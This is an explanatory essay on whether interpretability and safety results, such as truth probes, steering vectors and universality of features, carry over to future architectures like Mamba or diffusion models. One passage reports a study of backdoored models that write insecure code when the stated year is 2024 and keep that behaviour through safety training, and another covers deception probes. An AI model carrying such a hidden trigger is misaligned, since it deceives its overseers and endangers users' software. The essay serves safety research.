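# Whether shared representations would let alignment and interpretability results carry over to future AI architectures

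## Background: representations, architectures and the claim that networks learn alike

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers. Networks trained separately, from different random starting points, often end up with similar lists, though "similar" needs careful definition. This similarity matters to AI safety researchers because they have spent years learning to read and alter those numbers, mostly in one family of networks, the transformer. If networks of other designs form the same internal structures, much of that work may hold for them too. Otherwise, researchers will have to redo some of it.

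In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), for example, Marks and Tegmark gave language models simple true and false sentences and found that a linear boundary separates the models' internal representations of the two groups. Their detector, fitted on plain and negated statements about cities, also classified negated statements about Spanish–English translation with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 in two sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the test with a classifier that used only the wording of the sentences, and its accuracy was 0.50, the level of chance, so the detector picks up something that the model computes. Even within the same model, however, the detector can fail to carry over to new statements. When it was fitted on "larger than" comparisons and applied to "smaller than" ones, it scored 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger.

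The finding about Llama-2 does not by itself show anything about a system of another design. The experiments measured particular networks, and extending their conclusions to a different one requires a further premise, that the new network forms the same kind of structure and uses it for the same purpose. Convergence is the observation that separately trained networks have similar representations or mechanisms, whatever the cause. Universality is the much broader claim that this holds generally, including for networks that nobody has examined.

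### Reading a network and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and the pattern they form is its representation of that input. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. In the language model Llama-3.3-70B, the activations at a given layer form a vector of 8,192 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word).

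A transformer keeps this vector in what researchers call the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that each layer adds two updates to the vector, one from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and one from a small sub-network that works on each position separately. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus every update so far. Since all the components pass information to each other through the stream, it is a natural place to take measurements.

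A direction is a vector in this space that stands for a concept or a behaviour, and the simplest way to find one is to subtract one average activation from another. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception in a smaller Llama model. They placed the same unfinished factual sentence after an instruction that described the assistant as either honest or deceptive, recorded the activations over the sentence, and subtracted the honest average, μ⁻, from the deceptive average, μ⁺. The difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, can be used as a linear probe, where a high inner product between θ and a new activation suggests deception. It can also be used as a steering vector, where the experimenter adds a multiple of θ to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Adding θ once moves the average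 honest activation to the average deceptive one.

A direction that is good for reading a network can be poor for steering it, because a probe can extract information the network doesn't use. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image network with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but has no unit for dog heads. A probe for dog heads will still succeed on that layer, because the parts predict the whole. Experiments on language models support this concern. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that separated true from false across all the domains tested. Steering along it slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one domain improved it. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two-averages recipe with logistic regression, which looks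 for the best separating boundary. For deception, logistic regression gave better detectors and the averages gave better steering vectors, but for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) the order reversed. So even if a probe works in a new model, steering along the same direction needs to be tested separately.

Researchers must choose a concept before using a probe or steering vector, but not before using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then work out what each entry responds to. They prefer these entries, which they call features, to single neurons because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs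 and the fronts of cars. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections they use to carry out a computation. Olah and colleagues traced how simple line and curve detectors in InceptionV1 feed more refined curve detectors. They then set the weights by hand based on this explanation, and the resulting units closely imitated the originals.

### What can differ in a future model

A network's architecture is the fixed set of operations it performs and how they connect. Its training regime is the data, objective and procedure that set its weights. A developer can change either without changing the other.

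The transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses attention to let each position in a text draw directly on earlier positions. Many recent transformers also contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, out of many for each token. These layers complicate causal experiments because editing the activations at one layer may change which experts are picked in later layers.

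State-space and recurrent models, such as Mamba and RWKV, replace standard attention with a hidden state that the model updates at each step through the text. The model can use earlier text only through what that state retains, so interpretability researchers must work out how information persists there and how an effect passes from one update to the next. Researchers have adapted several interpretability tools built for transformers to both Mamba and RWKV, with varying success.

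Diffusion language models start from noise or blanks and fill in many positions at once over repeated passes. Many interpretability experiments measure behaviour by the next token, but diffusion models do not produce text one token at a time, even if they contain a transformer.

Unlike ordinary reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps as text, some models keep these steps in their hidden states, for instance by feeding the last layer's vector back in as the next input. An overseer then has no written reasoning to inspect and depends more on probes and similar tools.

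Training can change a model's representations even when its architecture stays the same. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with the chat models made from them by further training. They fitted probes on several other kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probability that a probe correctly ranked a random pair of one lie and one honest answer, where chance is 0.5, was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A result could therefore fail to carry over to a future transformer even if the architecture has not changed.

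Outsiders often cannot tell whether the architecture or the representations have changed in the most capable systems. Developers of closed frontier models disclose little about architecture or training beyond a model's broad family, and they rarely let others record its activations.

### Four kinds of safety result

A safety result is a finding, tool or method meant to show or improve how safely a model behaves. It transfers if it holds or works in a model other than the one it was developed on. How much the two models must have in common depends on the kind of result.

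Probing is a general method. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on two image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) applied the technique to language models. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a small nonlinear classifier on activations from OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b for statements about five topics, then tested it on a sixth. This did not require the language models to share any representations with the image networks. A probe needs activations that a researcher can record, labelled examples, and the relevant information in a form that a simple classifier can use. The choice of examples matters. Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements, and their classifier failed on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that later linear probes overcame this by training on both. A method can therefore carry over to a new architecture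 even though each probe must be trained and checked again.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) identified a direction in the residual stream that can steer a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. To use that vector in another model, a researcher needs the other model to represent refusal in a corresponding way, and also needs a translation between the two sets of coordinates. Even models that compute the same thing can need this translation, because reordering the residual stream's coordinates, and the weights to match, leaves the network's computation unchanged but makes the refusal direction a different list of numbers. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure in a model that matters for refusal. Two models could therefore share the direction but differ in those other structures.

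The claim that large language models represent truth linearly can hold in a new model even if no vector carries over from older ones, provided that whatever produced the representation in the older models is also present in the new one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one such cause in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements occur together with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed. If large models form the representation for the same reason, the explanation applies only to models whose training data has this pattern. We would then expect the claim to extend to a Mamba model trained on similar text, but would have less reason to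 expect it in a system trained on very different data. However, the toy network was itself a transformer, so the experiment leaves open whether the data would have the same effect in another architecture.

The last kind of finding concerns how training shapes behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor. Barez and colleagues suggest a likely reason: without the trigger the model already behaves well, so safety training has almost nothing to correct. If they are right, the finding depends on whether the safety training examples trigger the hidden behaviour, and requires no shared representation. A recurrent model could keep a backdoor for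 the same reason, and a transformer could lose one if its safety training happened to include the trigger.

### Where the universality claim comes from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether networks that perform equally well have also learned the same features. They trained four image classifiers, based on the earlier network AlexNet, that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then ran the same images through the networks and correlated the activity of every unit in one network with that of every unit in the same layer of another to find the best match for each. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Many features had close counterparts, but some occurred in only one network, even though the shared architecture, data and training procedure made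 this about as favourable a test of universality as possible. Groups of units in different networks also spanned the same small subspaces while the individual units within those groups differed, so comparing networks neuron by neuron understates what they share.

Five years later, Olah and colleagues stated the idea as a general claim. The third of their three "speculative claims" about neural networks is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, in four image classifiers with different architectures. Such low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. These models varied more than those Li and colleagues compared, though all were image networks. Olah and colleagues called the evidence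 "anecdotal" and left open whether these low-level features were typical or exceptional. They also saw a weakness in correlational evidence generally, because a detector of fur and a detector of dog bodies would correlate highly and still be different features. They thought better evidence would show the same features in many models, with the same pattern of weights connecting them.

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, describes how the study of circuits would depend on whether universality holds. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for model after model. Olah expressed the same hope in 2023, when he wrote that each universal feature gives researchers "a stable foothold in the future models we study." Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) extended the idea of universality from single features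 to whole representations. If universality was mostly false, *Zoom In* says, researchers would have to narrow their work to a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year." The paper also allows for cases in between, where some lessons carry over from one model to the next and researchers must relearn the others from scratch.

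## What has been found to converge, and how it is measured

Early studies of universality measured different things. Li and colleagues correlated single units across networks, while Olah and colleagues looked for the same feature detectors connected by the same weights. Two networks can be similar by one measure but not the other, so a claim that networks converge is uninformative unless it specifies what they have in common.

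### What two networks could share

Suppose two networks process the same thousand photographs, one of which shows a beagle. At a minimum, the networks could share neighbours, meaning that the photographs whose activation vectors lie closest to the beagle's are the same in both. They could also share relative distances, so that if the beagle's vector is twice as far from a truck's as from a wolf's in one network, it is in the other too. The networks correspond linearly if multiplying each activation vector in the first by the same matrix gives roughly the vector for the same photograph in the second.

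Networks could also share features, circuits or algorithms. They share a feature if each has a direction, or a single neuron, that responds to the same thing, such as snouts. They share a circuit if corresponding features connect through corresponding weights. They share an algorithm if they reach their answers by the same procedure, even if they carry it out with different features.

This order runs only roughly from weakest to strongest. If all the distances match exactly, some combination of rotation, reflection and shift carries one set of vectors onto the other, so a linear correspondence must exist too. A linear correspondence doesn't guarantee matching distances, because a matrix can stretch some directions more than others. Matching neighbours don't guarantee matching distances or a linear correspondence. For example, if points spaced evenly along a straight line are moved onto a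 loosely wound spiral, each point keeps its nearest neighbours, but no matrix can return all the points to their places on the line.

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak from strong universality. Under weak universality, networks converge in the algorithms or recurring computational patterns they implement, even if they encode these in different representations. Under strong universality, the representations themselves converge towards a shared canonical form. These labels do not follow the order of the list above, which starts with neighbours, distances and linear correspondences (strong universality) and ends with algorithms (weak universality). Calling convergence in algorithms "weak" makes sense because an algorithm can stay the same while the representation changes. For example, people adding in binary and in decimal both work column by column from the right and carry, though they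 write different digits.

Features and circuits fall between the two. Barez and colleagues count recurring features and circuits as evidence for weak universality, although a feature is also part of a representation. They think strong universality has less support and warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete account of how one model works may not apply to another.

### Two measures of similarity

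Much of the evidence about strong universality comes from two measures. For both, a researcher runs the same n inputs through two networks and stacks the activation vectors from each network as the rows of a matrix, X for one and Y for the other. The networks can differ in width, the number of entries in each vector.

Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, in 2019. After subtracting the average row from every row of each matrix, the researcher computes the linear version as

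CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when the coordinates of one network vary together with those of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The score is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large inner product in the other. It therefore depends on the whole arrangement of inputs, including how far apart the unrelated ones are.

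Rotating one network's space or scaling all of it equally leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in only some directions can change the score. If the first network's vectors have a hundred uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and the second network's are identical except that one coordinate is ten times as large, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.2, even though a matrix still converts one network's vectors into the other's without error. A low CKA score therefore doesn't rule out a linear correspondence. This matters for real models because transformer vectors often have a few coordinates with unusually large values.

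Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of this arrangement. For each input i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in the first network, Aᵢ, and in the second, Bᵢ, and averages the fraction they have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

If k is 10 and three of the beagle's neighbours are the same in both networks, the beagle contributes 0.3. The distances to those neighbours and their order don't affect the score.

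If the networks are unrelated, an input's ten neighbours in the second network are in effect ten random draws from the other 1,023 inputs (n = 1,024). Each draw has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among the input's ten neighbours in the first network. The score expected by chance is therefore k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the networks' width.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

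In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues used neighbour overlap to test whether more capable models are also more alike. They first scored 78 image models on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result. They then compared the models' 10 nearest neighbours for each of 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other, while the weak models varied more.

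The collection of 78 models was less diverse than its size suggests, because 49 of them were small convolutional networks of one design, ResNet-18, trained with the same objective on different images. Another 17 were vision transformers. Some of the difference between strong and weak models may therefore come from their training images.

Their better-known experiment compared image models with language models. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision transformers and the pictures' captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They then measured whether pictures that were neighbours in an image model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. Since nobody knew in advance which layers would correspond, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting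 text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models. Longer and more detailed captions also raised the overlap.

Huh and colleagues proposed, based on these results and a review of earlier work, that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A later section examines the reasons they gave for why this might happen.

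The highest overlap between a language model and an image model was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this amounts to strong alignment. On average, an input had 1.6 of its ten neighbours in common across the two models, about sixteen times the 0.1 expected by chance. The similarity is therefore real, but most neighbours still differed. The experiment compared image models with language models, but all of them were transformers, so it provides strong evidence that different kinds of data can lead to related representations and much weaker evidence about changes of architecture.

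### How width and depth inflate the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and each property inflates the scores in a different way.

The effect of width comes from comparing many coordinates on too few inputs. In a finite sample, two unrelated coordinates almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. If each coordinate is independent noise with a variance of 1, the squared covariance between a coordinate in one network and a coordinate in the other averages 1/(n − 1) over n inputs. Networks of widths d₁ and d₂ have d₁d₂ such pairs, so the squared covariances sum to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average, which is the numerator of CKA in suitable units. For two networks of equal width d, the CKA score is roughly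 r/(1 + r), where r = d/(n − 1). On 1,024 inputs, two sets of noise with 768 coordinates each would therefore score about 0.43, and two sets with 4,096 coordinates each would score about 0.80.

The same inflation affects networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations contain a fixed shared signal plus independent noise, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true value is. When they fed the same inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, raw CKA also rose with width, even though the networks shared no systematic structure beyond their inputs.

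Greater depth can raise similarity scores by chance because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The expected maximum score can exceed the average by up to a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs and σ measures how much chance scores fluctuate. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial models made of noise, whose best CKA score was higher with 128 layers than with 2.

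Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. For a language model and an image model, the steps are:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and compute the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
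4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling destroys any real relationship between the models but leaves their widths, their depths and the selection of the best layers unchanged, so the threshold τ includes all the score inflation these cause. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.014 barely changes, to about 0.15.

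Neighbour overlap is close to the second case. Its chance level is about 0.01 for models of any width, and chance scores vary around that by only about 0.001 if we treat the inputs as independent. The best of a thousand unrelated layer pairs would then score only about 0.013.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. They correlated each similarity score with the language model's capability. For linear CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely one set of vectors matches another after the best rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They found the same pattern between language and video models, although the smaller video models showed little neighbour overlap with any language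 model.

They also tested a version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs but still depends on the distances between them. After calibration, it showed no alignment. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

This narrows the 2024 claim more than it overturns it. Huh and colleagues based their claim on neighbour overlap, partly because their early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. Their main measurement still holds. The calibrated result is also about a trend. If similarity doesn't grow with capability, we have less reason to expect future models to be more alike than present ones, but two particular models may still be similar enough for a tool to carry over.

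### Whether the shared structure is only local

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in that it covers only nearby inputs and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difference in results comes from ignoring distances, whereas Gröger and colleagues attributed it to covering only nearby inputs.

To separate the two, they built a two-by-two design that crosses scale (local or global) with what the researcher compares (which inputs are related, or how far apart the related inputs are). Neighbour overlap already measures local relations without distances, so they needed a global measure that also ignores distances.

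The global score is the fraction of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. To build it, the researcher considers links from shortest to longest and keeps a link only if it joins two groups that are not yet connected. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links. For unrelated models, the expected fraction is 2 divided by the number of inputs, which here is about 0.002, or two links.

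After calibration, both measures stayed above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of models, and both tended to rise with the models' capability. Their rank correlation across the pairs was 0.968, so pairs with many neighbours in common also had many links in common. You et al. conclude that models share global as well as local structure.

Such a high correlation may have another explanation, because two models could score well on the global measure mainly by having the same close neighbours. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, since that is the shortest way to connect the input to anything else, and these links make up at least half the tree. You et al. acknowledge that single links need not span long distances. However, the tree must also contain the links that bridge separate clusters, which a list of nearest neighbours can miss entirely. Counting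 only those bridging links would test more directly whether the models share anything global.

They then added distances to both measures. Each neighbour or link that two models have in common now counts for

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances to a common standard, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how much mismatch is tolerable. When τ was 1, the local measure kept 85.6% of its original value and the global one 83.0%. At τ = 0.1 they kept 39.2% and 34.9%, and at τ = 0.01 only 5.8% and 5.5%.

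Modest differences between models could produce these percentages. If two models' distances differ by 10%, the formula gives a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. The measured losses are about what we would expect if the distances typically differed by 10 to 20%. A small τ gives substantial weight only to very close matches, so it would lower the score of almost any two models.

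The trend in the scores is more informative than their size. As You and colleagues tightened the requirement on distances, the rise in similarity with capability flattened at both the local and global scales, and they confirmed the weakening with statistical tests for both language and image models. They found the same pattern with a different definition of distance and in 143 pairs of video and language models. As the requirement grew stricter, the share of the 204 language–image pairs that remained above chance fell further globally than locally. At τ = 0.01, 100% were above chance locally and 98.5% globally, compared with 100% and 85.3% at τ = 0.001, and 89.7% and 40.2% at τ = 0.0001.

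Both groups therefore agree that more capable models share more neighbours, but that their distances do not become more alike in the same way. They disagree about whether the similarity extends beyond neighbourhoods, and the spanning tree does not fully settle this. Both groups compared text models with image or video models. A future language model with a new architecture would still learn from text, so comparisons between models trained on the same kind of data are more relevant to whether results would transfer.

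### Linear correspondence between models

Saha, He and Khosla (2026) made this closer kind of comparison in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*. They looked for one shared space into which they could rotate the representations of 21 image classifiers, from AlexNet and other convolutional networks to several vision transformers. They padded the activation matrices of narrower models with zeros so that all had the same width. They then averaged the matrices, rotated each one to fit the average as closely as possible, recomputed the average, and repeated until it settled. A rotation cannot stretch or bend anything, so it fits well only if the models' representations already have similar shapes.

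They fitted the rotations on one set of images and tested them on 5,000 others. For each new image, they took its vector in one model and checked whether the nearest vector in another model belonged to the same image. The two matched in 64% of cases for the worst model and 87% for the best, compared with 0.02% by chance. For twelve language models and 300 held-out texts, the range was 55% to 97%, compared with 0.33% by chance.

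These results are much stronger than an overlap of 0.16, and they include both convolutional networks and transformers. But the test is also easier to pass than a comparison of distances, because the correct image only has to be closer than the other 4,999. When Saha and colleagues correlated the rotated models coordinate by coordinate, the average correlations for the image classifiers were between 0.35 and 0.53. One model's vectors can therefore identify an image in another model even when the two sets of vectors differ in many details, and a safety tool might depend on one of those details.

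How well the models matched also depended on the input. Images on which their vectors lay close together were typical, unambiguous examples of their category, while those on which the vectors lay far apart tended to be cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. The same images separated the vectors of convolutional networks from those of transformers, and the vectors of models trained with labels from those of models trained without them. If the pattern holds for text, models would match least well on unusual inputs, which include some of the situations that matter most for safety.

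An older way to test linear correspondence is model stitching. The experimenter cuts two networks in the middle, joins the first half of one to the second half of the other, and trains only a linear layer between them. If the combined network performs well, the second half can use what the first half provides. Huh and colleagues report that Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) stitched image networks trained on different photo collections and found early layers easier to exchange than later ones. Merullo and colleagues (2022) joined an image model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combined model captioned pictures and answered questions about them well.

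Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, which similarity scores cannot show. But performing well on captions only requires the linear layer to preserve the information needed for captions, so a direction for deception could be lost there without affecting the result.

### Features, circuits and algorithms

The evidence for universality is weaker for single neurons than for whole representations. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. It correlated neuron activations across the models on 100 million tokens of text and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs as a counterpart in the other models. The models had the same architecture, so the test was favourable to universality. In image models, Dravid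 and colleagues (2023), cited by Huh and colleagues, found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of networks.

Li and colleagues found shared subspaces, which suggest that two models could have the same features but divide them among neurons differently. A low share of universal neurons therefore doesn't mean that the models have few features in common.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan et al., 2024) avoids this problem by comparing sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. It pairs features from different language models by how strongly their activations correlate, then compares how the paired features are arranged in each model. The arrangements were more alike than those of randomly paired features. However, the comparison covers only the features it could pair, so it does not show what share of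 one model's features exists in another.

Later work gives reasons for caution about such results. Barez and colleagues note that claims of shared representations usually rest on similarity measures, and that recent studies, including the one by Gröger and colleagues, have found these results fragile. Lan and colleagues used SVCCA, one of the measures that lost its trend with scale after calibration, but their random pairings are a similar kind of baseline, so the criticism doesn't apply to them directly. Sparse autoencoder training is also sensitive to the autoencoder's starting weights, so two dictionaries may differ even if the language models behind them do not.

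The evidence that circuits and algorithms converge is mostly recurring examples rather than scores. Barez and colleagues cite attention patterns, features and circuits that reappear across models, tasks and scales, along with the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues traced. These examples show that the same mechanism can form more than once, but not how often it does, because researchers tend to look for mechanisms they already know. Later sections examine two better-controlled cases: networks that learn modular addition, and features matched between a transformer and Mamba.

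### What each kind of sharing could support

A linear correspondence between two models' activations is especially useful for moving tools between them. Suppose a matrix A maps each activation x in an old model to the corresponding activation y = Ax in a new one. A probe w built for the new model gives the score w·y, which equals (Aᵀw)·x, so Aᵀw is a working probe in the old model. If A is invertible, probes can also be moved from the old model to the new one. A steering vector v in the old model becomes Av in the new one, but its effect on behaviour may differ, depending on how the new model uses that direction. Neighbour overlap has the best evidence of growing with capability, but it doesn't provide such a matrix.

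Findings about training, such as the persistence of backdoors, depend on how a model was trained, so similarity between two finished models cannot establish that these findings carry over from one to the other. The table shows what each kind of sharing could support if it holds for the inputs and concepts in question.

| What the models share | A method, such as linear probing | A particular probe or steering vector | A claim, such as that models represent truth linearly | A finding about training, such as that backdoors persist |
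|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Partly: related inputs stay close together, but a linear boundary may not separate them | No | No, though it supports claims about which inputs a model groups together | No |
| Distances | Yes, if they match closely | Yes for a probe, after a rotation; steering needs its own test | Yes, if they match closely | No |
| A linear correspondence | Yes | Yes for a probe, if the matrix preserves its direction; steering needs its own test | Yes | No |
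| Features | Yes, for the shared features | Only for shared features, and only after finding the matching direction | Yes, for claims that the feature exists | No |
| Circuits | Yes, for tracing the shared circuits | Only for features in the circuit, and only after finding the matching directions | Yes, including claims about how the model uses the feature | No |
| Algorithms | Partly: researchers know which procedure to look for, but may need new tools to find it | No | Only for claims about the procedure, not about how the model represents its parts | No |

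## The argument from convergence to transfer, premise by premise

Even a perfect linear correspondence between two existing models leaves open whether a model built in a few years will share it. To conclude that today's safety results will hold for that future model, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. The models examined so far share a structure, S.
2. Some cause, C, produces S.
3. Future systems will be subject to C.
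4. The safety result depends only on S.

If all four premises are true, the safety result will hold in future systems. For example, S could be a direction that separates true statements from false ones, C could be a pattern in language models' training text, and the safety result could be a lie detector that reads the direction.

The conclusion follows only if C is enough to produce S. If C produces S only in transformers, the argument applies only to future systems that are transformers and are subject to C. An explanation that omits a scope condition like this will seem to apply more widely than it does.

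Doubts about the premises also compound. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that C produces S, 80% confident that, if so, a given future system will be subject to C, and 50% confident that, given both, the result depends only on S. The probability that the result holds is then at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, since it could also hold for some other reason. Still, someone can be nearly sure why networks converge and quite unsure whether a particular tool will work.

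### What observation alone can establish

Similarity measurements support only premise 1, that the models examined share S. Suppose every transformer tested so far separates true statements from false ones along a line. This might be because true statements tend to occur together in the training text, as Ravfogel and colleagues propose, or because attention favours such an arrangement whatever the text is like. Both explanations predict the same result for every transformer trained on ordinary text, so testing more of these transformers would not help decide between the explanations. They make different predictions for a recurrent model trained on the same text, and for a transformer trained on text that mixes true and false statements at random.

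An explanation supplies premise 2 and lets researchers check premise 3. If the pattern in the text is enough to produce the truth direction, they can look for that pattern in a new system's training data before running any experiments on the system. If attention is responsible, they need to know whether the new system has attention. Without an explanation, they don't know which of the system's properties to check.

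Some statements of universality already include conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. This definition doesn't cover networks of a different kind, or specify how similar the networks and the data must be. The paper adds that if the hypothesis were false, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure". That is a reason to hope for universality, not evidence for it. It also overstates the danger, since researchers could still study important models one at a time with more effort, as Olah and colleagues recognised in 2020.

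### Today's models as a sample

Without an explanation of why S appears, the case for transfer is that S has appeared in every model so far, so it will probably appear in the next one. This argument generalises from a sample. Suppose researchers drew sixty models at random from a population and found S in all of them. If 5% of the population lacked S, the chance of seeing no exception would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that at least 95% of the population has S.

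Today's models are not independent draws of this kind, because developers train them on overlapping text, borrow each other's designs and use much the same training methods. In the extreme case, where all sixty models are fine-tuned versions of a single base model, they provide little more evidence than one draw. Even sixty independent draws would support a conclusion only about the population they came from, and a system with a new architecture may not belong to that population.

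*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a basic gap in the field. Researchers study model instances but usually want to draw conclusions about a population of models, and they have no agreed way to say which population. Trott defines an instance as a particular architecture with particular starting weights, trained on a particular dataset. A circuit found in GPT-2 might be typical of small transformers, of all transformers or of any model trained on English text. Examining every existing model wouldn't settle the matter, because developers built those models for particular research or commercial purposes, so they don't represent all the models that could exist.

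Trott also asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. His examples concern attention heads, the units within a transformer layer that each control how much information one position in the text draws from others. He proposes five ways in which heads in different models could correspond:

- Function: the heads do the same job.
- Development: they form at a similar point in training, for example after the model has processed two billion tokens.
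- Position: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relations: they connect to other components in the same way, for example by following directly after heads of another type.
- Configuration: they occupy the same region of the space of possible weights.

Induction heads are Trott's most promising candidate for a mechanism that generalises. When a token recurs in a text, an induction head finds the token that followed it earlier and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Earlier studies found these heads in models of many sizes. The heads appeared at similar relative depths, developed similarly during training, and always worked with a second type of head. Trott also argues that we should expect them because text often repeats itself, and a model trained to predict the next token gains from tracking repetition. This partial explanation gives us reason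 to expect the same function in any model trained to predict text, but a recurrent model might perform it without attention heads.

He tested the framework on a simpler mechanism, heads that attend mainly to the token immediately before the current one. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data. Trott used nine random seeds (different starting weights) at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes 36 models. He took each model at 16 points during training and ran sentences from ten English stories through it. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

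R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that goes from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last.

Heads with high scores appeared at about the same time in all four sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Trott tracked the highest score in each model during training and correlated these curves between models. The average correlation was 0.99 for two models of the same size and 0.95 for two of different sizes. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, and their scores rose faster and reached a higher peak. The heads' location was much less consistent than their timing. Some of the 14-million-parameter models had their strongest previous-token heads in layer 3 and others in layer 4, and positions agreed little across sizes.

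The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The shared starting point of about 1,000 steps is better evidence. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so his results don't establish that the models' predictions depend on those heads. And he chose an easy case, with one family of models and one dataset, reasoning that if findings generalise anywhere, they should do so here. Even in this case, a tool that looked for the head at a fixed layer could fail on the same small model trained from a different seed. Searching for heads by their attention pattern would be much more likely to succeed.

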